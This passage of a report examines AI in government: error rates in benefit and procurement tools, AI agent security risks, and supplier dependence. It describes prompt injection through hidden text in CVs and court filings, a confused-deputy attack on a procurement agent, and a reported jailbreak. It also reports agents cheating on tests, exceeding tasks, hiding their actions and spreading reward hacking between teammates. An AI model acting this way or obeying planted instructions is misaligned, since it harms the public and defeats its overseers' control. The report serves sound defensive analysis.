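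Opposition staff on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) analysed more than 650 VA contracts that ended between January and May 2025 and judged that most were for direct services to veterans or for critical operations. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, including how much career experts had been involved. They complained in their letter that a list of ended contracts the VA had sent to Congress was full of errors. Such errors would make it difficult for outsiders to trace a cancellation to the tool.

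Lavingia published a version of his code, and some contractors asked him how to avoid cancellation. A company that knows which pages a model reads can write those pages to suit the model, and a dishonest company could hide instructions in them.

DOGE also used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, and the recipients went to court. In May 2026, the year after the cuts, a federal judge ruled that DOGE had no authority to end the grants, worth more than $100 million, and that it had unconstitutionally discriminated against certain viewpoints, as The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reported. The 143-page opinion also criticised how officials had used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). A more accurate tool would not have made the cancellations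 lawful, because DOGE lacked the authority to make them.

### Error rates measured in 2026

Newer language models are better than the one the VA had, and some agencies now test them before relying on them, but testing helps only if the results affect what the agency buys. Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, programs that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into medical notes. Each supplier's program had processed the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had checked the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that all 20 had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral that nobody mentioned, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

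The agency approved the scribes anyway because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, or 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A supplier needed 371 points to pass, so a program with no points for accuracy could lose another 139 elsewhere and still be approved. Two recordings are too few to show how often the scribes make mistakes in real clinics. Guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

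Britain tested its government chatbot on a larger scale. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits and visas using only the government's published guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. An error rate of 10% would mean 2,600 inaccurate answers to the 26,000 questions people asked in two pilots. Many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete rather than false, and the chatbot links to the guidance so users can check. The chatbot makes no decisions about anyone, but a person who gets an incomplete answer about the conditions for a benefit may fill in the form wrongly, and the staff who handle the claim will not see what the chatbot said.

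The British Home Office has an LLM that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which specialists first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. With the remaining summaries, caseworkers spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript. A check of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without the tool.

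That result is encouraging, but it applies to summaries that specialists had already checked. The pilots did not test what happens when a caseworker receives one of the faulty 9%. The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day, the responsible minister answered a parliamentary question about how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from caseworkers. He said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and cited regular quality checks and plans for collecting feedback (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He did not mention checking each summary in advance.

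The main protection is the requirement to read everything, which conflicts somewhat with the aim of saving time. Some caseworkers used the summary to refresh their memory, which is compatible with reading the full transcript. Others may start to skim the transcript, especially if most summaries prove reliable. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people affected by automation bias might not notice it. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, there is a significant risk that caseworkers who rely on summaries will overlook relevant evidence.

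### One fault in thousands of decisions

When software applies a rule wrongly, the mistake affects every file it processes, whereas a caseworker's misunderstanding affects only their own files. The VA's system for survivors' benefits is a good example, although it applies fixed rules and does not learn. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates and can grant a claim, set up the payment and send the letter without human involvement. It cannot refuse a claim, and refers any it cannot grant under the rules to a member of staff.

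The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the estimated 8,100 grants, but at least 2% involved wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million, and at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Later officials must normally accept findings in the survivor's favour, but at least 7,000 decisions left these out of the explanation to the survivor.

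An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020. The VA closed the report the same month without changing anything, and auditors still found similar errors in decisions from late 2025. The VA's separate quality checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. It did not cover everything the law requires in a letter, so a letter could omit a required finding and still pass.

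The harm is greater when software stops payments instead of granting them. British tax officials suspended child benefit for 23,794 parents in an anti-fraud campaign. According to Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, which cites The Guardian, 17,048 of them were entitled to the money, just over 1,100 were not, and the other cases remained open. About 94% of the suspensions in resolved cases were therefore wrong. One parent had missed a flight because their child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Few families on child benefit move abroad, so false alarms can outnumber real cases, as in a grid control room. But each false alarm here stopped a family's payments until the family could show it was entitled to them.

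US law is supposed to protect people from wrongful benefit cuts. Goldberg v. Kelly, a 1970 Supreme Court decision cited in The Contrarian's opinion article *The Algorithm Said No*, requires notice and a hearing before the government cuts off welfare. A 1988 law also forbids agencies to stop benefits because of an unverified computer match. The article argues that agencies follow these rules in form but not in substance, for example by giving only a code as the reason. In Michigan, an automated system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong.

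Human review can reverse many bad decisions. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began using AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and the figure rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. This means the physicians approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed. Some of these requests may have failed at first because of missing paperwork rather than an AI error, and the figures cover a short period in one state.

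Reviews that depend on complaints miss many mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, 5% of them wrong, and one in ten of the people who received a wrong decision appeals. The agency receives 500 justified appeals, or 0.5% of its decisions, and may conclude that the system works well. The other 4,500 people may not understand the letter, may not have the papers, or may assume that the computer is right. If the agency examines the 500 successful appeals, it may find that they all succeeded for the same reason, and can then correct the other 4,500 cases without waiting for complaints. The government had that opportunity for years with the tribunal decisions on Robodebt.

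Agencies sometimes cannot count the people their mistakes affect. A new law in New Zealand required some benefit recipients to confirm their circumstances every 52 weeks. Fewer of them did so online than officials had expected, so paper forms piled up, and some people lost payments although they had replied. The prime minister told Parliament that no such errors had occurred. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that when the errors came to light in August 2026, the ministry could not say how many people they had affected, because the information was in individual files. The ministry apologised and repaid those people.

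### Mistakes by human officials

Leaving all these decisions to people would have drawbacks too. In early 2025 the VA took an average of 130 days to decide a disability claim, and a correct decision after four months may be little use to someone who cannot pay the rent. Automation has already shortened some waits. By December 2025, the VA was processing 65% of education claims within a day without human action, according to Briefly's *Digital GI bill delays are a reflection of VA's IT management problem*.

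The VA uses software to gather evidence for disability claims, but staff make the decisions. A VA official told Congress that staff can look for any information the tool has missed (Government Executive, 2026). At the same hearing, a congresswoman said veterans' representatives in her district had the impression that decisions were faster but errors were increasing.

Better evidence comes from cases where staff disagree with the software. The VA's rating program suggests disability ratings and warns staff about possible mistakes, but staff can override it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) checked a sample of 244 overrides and estimated that staff made 50,800 in six months of 2024. In two of the five categories, covering repeat medical examinations and double-counted symptoms, 37% of overrides were unjustified or badly explained. Some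 led to needless examinations or wrong payments.

The same audit shows why staff need the power to override the program. About 5,200 of the 50,800 overrides were wrong in substance, so staff were right to depart from the program roughly nine times out of ten. The VA could have used these cases to correct its software and train its staff, but in 2020 it stopped having its quality teams review overrides.

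## AI agents with access to government systems

An AI agent takes some actions without waiting for a person to approve them. Its core is usually an LLM, which developers connect to software tools, outside data and a memory of earlier steps. Given a goal, the agent picks an action, reads the result and picks the next one until it reaches the goal or gives up. Some agents also start other agents to do part of the work. Staff can override a mistake by the VA's rating program before it affects a veteran, but an agent's mistake may already have changed a record by the time anyone reads about it.

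### Where agencies use agents now

The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices, has agents that help staff with tasks from managing meetings to reviewing products before they go on sale, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026). At the Department of Veterans Affairs, agents in the contact centre help collect information from patients. In July, the department gave the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, and Salesforce says its agents will route cases and verify benefits. The US tax authority, the IRS, uses Salesforce's agents to process requests in three offices, including its appeals office. A Salesforce executive promised that these agents would not pay out money or make final decisions.

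Agencies are also interested in agents for procurement. In MeriTalk's *Federal Leaders See AI Gains in Workforce Management, Procurement*, a National Guard official said AI tools, including agents, can analyse past requests for bids, find gaps in them and help write clearer contracts. None of these descriptions includes an agent that approves contracts or payments by itself.

It is hard to say how common agents are. MeriTalk's *Agentic AI Is Moving Into Federal Workflows, but Readiness Gaps Remain* describes a survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers in which 45% said their organisations used agents in at least one working process, but only 10% considered agents relevant to their operations today. Another survey found that 15% of federal technology executives had implemented them. Companies that sell technology services to government sponsored or helped run both surveys. In the first survey,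 94% said they were ready on security and oversight, while 35% had defined when a person must review an agent's work.

### A procurement agent, step by step

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and the US National Security Agency, describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent manage purchase approvals and write to suppliers.

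The organisation wants to avoid constant requests for access, so it gives the agent broad permissions in its financial systems, email and contract files. Staff check these permissions once, when they install the agent. The agent may be able to change old contracts even if its daily work only requires it to read them.

Over time, other agents begin to use the procurement agent's output. An agent that schedules payments, for example, might treat the procurement agent's approval of any contract as final. This trust can develop without anyone deciding on it, because the output is usually right.

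An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, such as a program that looks up suppliers' addresses. Staff guarded the tool lightly because it could do little harm on its own. The attacker uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own permissions. This lets the attacker alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, without triggering an alarm.

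The fraud is harder to find because the logs record the procurement agent changing a contract and approving a payment under its own identity, as it does every day. An auditor who searches for an unknown user will not find one. To discover the change, the auditor would need to compare the contract with a copy that the agent could not reach. The VA's contract values were in a public database, so an inflated price might show up there, but a public record is less likely to reveal a changed bank account.

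Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. The deputy is a program with powers the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets it to use them on their behalf. Similarly, a caretaker with keys to every room might open any door for anyone with a work order, so a thief could get in by forging a work order instead of stealing the keys.

The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

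| Group | What can go wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires, or someone steals its identity | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Developers make an insecure choice when they set the system up | A support agent checks permissions at start-up and relies on the old answer afterwards |
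| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs updates also deletes security logs because an insider asked it to |
| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused an error | Several agents handle a payment together and the separate logs do not explain the mistake |

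The groups overlap, as the procurement case shows. The agencies list it under privilege, but it also involves a design fault (permissions were checked only once), a structural one (the other agents' trust) and an accountability problem (the misleading logs). Fixing any one of these faults would have limited the damage. With narrower permissions, for instance, the attacker could have used the agent to read contracts but not to change them.

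Errors made by an AI agent are harder to investigate than errors in ordinary software. An agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice, so rerunning the job may not reproduce the error. Its logs can also be enormous, with repetitive text surrounding the few lines that matter. In a government agency, this affects the public as well as auditors, because a person appealing a decision needs to know how the agency reached it.

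### Documents that contain instructions

The attacker in the procurement case used a compromised tool, but an attacker can sometimes achieve the same result with an ordinary document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is difficult to prevent.

In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and badly written software runs the command. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. An LLM receives the developer's instructions and the document without that separation, as one sequence of text, and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it.

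A recruiter might use a model to judge whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate could add white text on a white background telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter would see a normal CV, but the model would receive both instructions and might follow the candidate's. Developers can mark which text is data, train models to prioritize the developers' instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures reduce the risk, but David C thinks that, unlike the risk from SQL injection, it may never disappear, and calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies.

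Some job candidates already hide prompts in their résumés. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study that found hidden prompts in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, or roughly 2,000.

A court, tax office or benefits agency often cannot stop accepting documents from a sender it distrusts, as a company can, because the law entitles people to file a claim and receive an answer. Many of these people have a strong personal interest in the result, and some are already in a dispute with the agency. The agency must therefore expect hostile text in its ordinary mail.

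In a 2026 Connecticut court case, a man representing himself hid white text in a motion, asking any AI model that reviewed it to agree with him. The judge noticed the text on a printout and ordered him to file on paper and in person from then on. The attempt could not have worked because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, as Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* points out.

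Two lawyers in a labour case in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, hid an instruction telling the court's AI to treat their filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. The labour courts' system, Galileu, flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed it. In a ruling on 12 May, the court fined the lawyers about US$16,000, which was 10% of the case's value of about R$842,500. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a paper from a Brazilian state bar association, describes the ruling as the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

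A week before the ruling, the courts of another Brazilian state, Minas Gerais, had warned their judges about the technique. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from the courts' research centre, lists ways to hide a prompt, including tiny type, file properties and image captions. One of its example prompts asks any AI agent that reads the document to grant free legal aid and emergency relief. The centre offers judges a standard prompt telling the model to ignore instructions from the parties. This may help, but the standard prompt is text in the same sequence as the parties' documents, so it has the weakness David C describes. The centre also wants a human to make the final decision.

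Both courts caught the attempt, but that is little evidence of how many go unnoticed. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 researchers hid text in a document and got Vincent, a commercial legal assistant on a platform that law firms and governments use, to display a fake login page. Anything a lawyer typed there would have gone to the attacker. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

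These systems mostly read and wrote text. The danger grows with the tools an agent can use, and David C advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Hidden text in an invoice might cause an assistant that only reads documents to produce a false summary, while the same text in the procurement agent's inbox might cause it to change a payment.

### How often hidden instructions work

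On 1 December, the American AI security company Gray Swan published test results showing that models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection (Gray Swan, 2026). The company, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, also tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best results. Attackers compromised them within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the weakest model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. That may appeal to agencies with confidential data, but open-weight models generally did worse in these tests.

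The 2.3% success rate is for 15 attacks, and the risk rises with more attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16%, and an attacker would need about 450 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At an agency that accepts documents from anyone, each attempt might require only filling in a form.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one attack on a task may resist similar ones too, so 450 attempts might achieve less than the calculation suggests. But attackers learn from their failures and can practise on a copy of an open-weight model without the agency noticing. The test measured only the models' own resistance. A screening system like the one in Brazil's labour courts could stop some attacks before they reach the model, and limits on an agent's permissions could make a successful attack harmless.

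### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In specification gaming, an agent achieves its literal goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they often require a restart. This increases uptime but leaves the system with flaws that the updates would have fixed.

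Infrastructure managers have good reason to value availability, so they can easily give an AI agent a goal such as "keep the server running" that leaves out conditions an experienced administrator would take for granted. An administrator knows that a restart at three in the morning is worth tolerating to avoid a break-in next month, but if the goal measures only running time, the restart counts only as a loss.

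An AI agent can harm people who have nothing to do with it, as a small case in Australia shows. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a person's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the incident an example of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, a risk its guidance had described three months earlier.

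Public agencies run waiting lists for services such as surgery and housing, where losing a place can do more harm than losing one in a gym class. An AI agent acting for one applicant could try to take another applicant's place on such a list. The agency would then have to deal with specification gaming by an agent it had neither bought nor tested.

Training can create a similar problem. Developers often train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, such as code that passes a set of tests. If the model can pass the tests without doing the task, it is rewarded for that too. NIST calls this reward hacking and says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a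 platform for AI researchers, while looking for the solution to a test.

AI agents do not reliably disclose their own cheating. CyberScoop reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks, the models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. The institute found no link between cheating and capability, so an agency cannot assume that buying a more advanced model will solve the problem.

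*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Such cases do happen, but the catalogue cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went unreported.

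### From a test rate to a workload

Across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's December tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a slightly different range, 0.7% to 9.5%, for the five OpenAI and Anthropic models it names, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one cheats more than the other.

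If these rates carried over to an agency's work, they would produce the following numbers of incidents in 10,000 tasks:

| Model | Cheating rate in the test | Incidents in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5,090 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 |

Even the 80 incidents could be hard to find. A supervisor who checked 100 of the 10,000 tasks at random would have a 45% chance of missing all 80. An incident in the sample could also go unnoticed, because a task that an agent has finished by cheating may look like a success.

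The cheating rates found in tests may well not carry over to routine work, because testers build their scenarios around opportunities to cheat, and a task such as forwarding a letter may offer none. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents meet such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work, but that does not mean every task offers one.

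Cheating rates vary widely between tests. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, almost three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. That was still the lowest rate of any model in the test. The next lowest was 39%, and Grok's was 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Published rates can help an agency rule out the worst models, but the agency would have to test an agent on its own tasks to estimate how many incidents to expect.

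### Cheating that spreads between agents

Multiplying a rate by 10,000 also assumes each agent works alone. Agents in one organisation often share files and build on one another's results, and an experiment from November 2026 suggests this can change their behaviour greatly.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

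When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same training and the same rule against cheating.

One reason may be that the agents treated acceptance as permission. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told in their instructions that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted that sentence. Another reason is that the record showed them a method that worked, which could explain why rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the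 record, 59 (34%) still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with none. Three rounds after the cheating started to spread, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In the smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than after.

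When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so not all models show the effect. All the tasks involved programming, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. It is therefore uncertain how often the effect would begin in an office or whether it would occur in other kinds of work.

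Government agents could easily share records that spread mistakes from one agent to another. An agent that handles permits might mark a missing certificate as received in order to close a file, and the case system might accept the file because every field is filled in. Other agents that use closed files as examples could then learn the same shortcut. A pilot with one agent would not reveal this problem. The mistakes would also cluster, so an office might have no incidents for months and then thousands in a week.

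### The case for using agents

Agencies that don't use agents also have problems, because people wait months for decisions and staff spend much of their time copying and checking information. In MeriTalk's survey, 62% of respondents who were using, testing or exploring agents reported benefits in software development, and 57% in checking and reconciling data. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure the benefits, but both kinds of work suit agents fairly well because people can often check the result.

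Cyber defence is another strong candidate for AI agents. Attackers can use agents too, and a team that reads every alert by hand may be too slow to stop them. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in its notice describing the July breach that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and giving agents more freedom only as confidence in them grows.

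Staff shortages create pressure to let AI agents work without human oversight. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer had the resources to keep a person involved (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let agents work without one only if they had minimal permissions and the agency managed risk well and had analysed its networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

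The disagreement is partly about which actions need human review. Reviewing 10,000 agent tasks at five minutes each takes 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one employee. If only a tenth of the tasks could do lasting harm, reviewing those would take about two weeks. An agency that has lost staff might manage only the smaller review. It would have to decide in advance which tasks to include, and only 35% of the organisations in MeriTalk's survey had defined rules of this kind.

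The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since abolishing a pointless form may be safer than automating it. Some current uses may already go beyond this advice. The VA's agents handle patient information, and the FDA's help with reviews of medical products, although FDA staff still make the decisions. Risk is also hard to judge one component at a time, since the attacker got into the procurement system through a tool that was itself low-risk.

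## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

An agency that limits its AI agents' permissions and checks their work can still lose them suddenly, because the model usually runs on a supplier's computers. Only a few companies make the most capable models. In 2026, two US government decisions took away models that public bodies were using, although the models were working normally. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Since the spring, the Pentagon has been removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems because of a disagreement over what the military may do with it.

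### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that used it to find software weaknesses before attackers did.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.

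Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order or its reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile actors could do the same. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the order by writing that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

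Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including smaller and older ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also argued that no supplier can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop new releases. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique.

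Before the order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model, or remote access to one, as something it could control under export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had said in earlier opinions that using cloud software from abroad was not an export, and a bill to change this was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Nobody outside the department therefore had a formal chance to point out which public bodies were using the models.

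One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA). Its red teams, authorised staff who attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, lost Mythos because their access came through Project Glasswing, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from adversaries, but it cut off American defenders. Cyber defenders in allied countries lost access too, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British government spent a weekend asking for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reported.

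The main fallback was an older model, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. One of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of Mythos. Fable had been public for only three days, so probably few agencies had built a service around it. The same order would have disrupted agencies far more if they had been using the model for a year.

Switching to a competitor's newest model might not have helped. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Competing suppliers may therefore not be independent sources of AI if they are subject to the same government.

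On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, which Anthropic described as operating and defending critical infrastructure (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Some foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos.

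### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

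After the talks failed, President Trump told most agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, according to PBS. On 3 March the defence secretary formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label more often applied to foreign adversaries.

He relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found the Pentagon's action under the first law unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld its action under the second by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires the supplier to have a bad motive. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had none but held that the second law does not require one. The dissenting judge thought that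 the second law also requires a bad motive.

According to Steptoe, the majority relied on evidence that Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the military considered necessary.

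A grid operator could have the same worry about any hosted model, since the supplier decides what the model will refuse to do. But an operator can plan around a refusal announced in the supplier's terms much more easily than one that first appears during an emergency.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

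Civilian agencies had reacted within days of Trump's order. FedScoop reported that the Treasury, NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration stopped using Anthropic's products or planned to. The health department pointed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. Defense One (2026) reported that the State Department kept its internal chatbot running by replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's and before that year's US presidential election.

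The Pentagon had a harder time replacing Claude. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The replacement system also needs a new security certification, which Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimates will take 12 to 18 months, according to Parameter. Parameter also reports that some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Some military users put off switching, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was over, according to Air Force Times.

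A Pentagon memo of 6 March also allowed use beyond the six months for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. In April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using an early version of Mythos, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, almost a month before the department's own deadline, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The department's deadline was therefore about seven months after Trump's order. These accounts describe inconvenience and delay, but none measures how much work the Pentagon lost.

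### How a shared model changes the odds

When several public bodies use one model, losing it is a common-cause failure. If three agencies each have a system that is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are down at once is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

If a tenth of each agency's failures come from a model they all use, that model takes down all three systems at once 0.1% of the time. The other failures are still independent and add less than one in a million to the chance of a simultaneous outage. All three agencies are therefore down together about a thousand times as often as before.

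| Time down in a year | No shared model | A tenth of failures from a shared model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each agency | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| All three together | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

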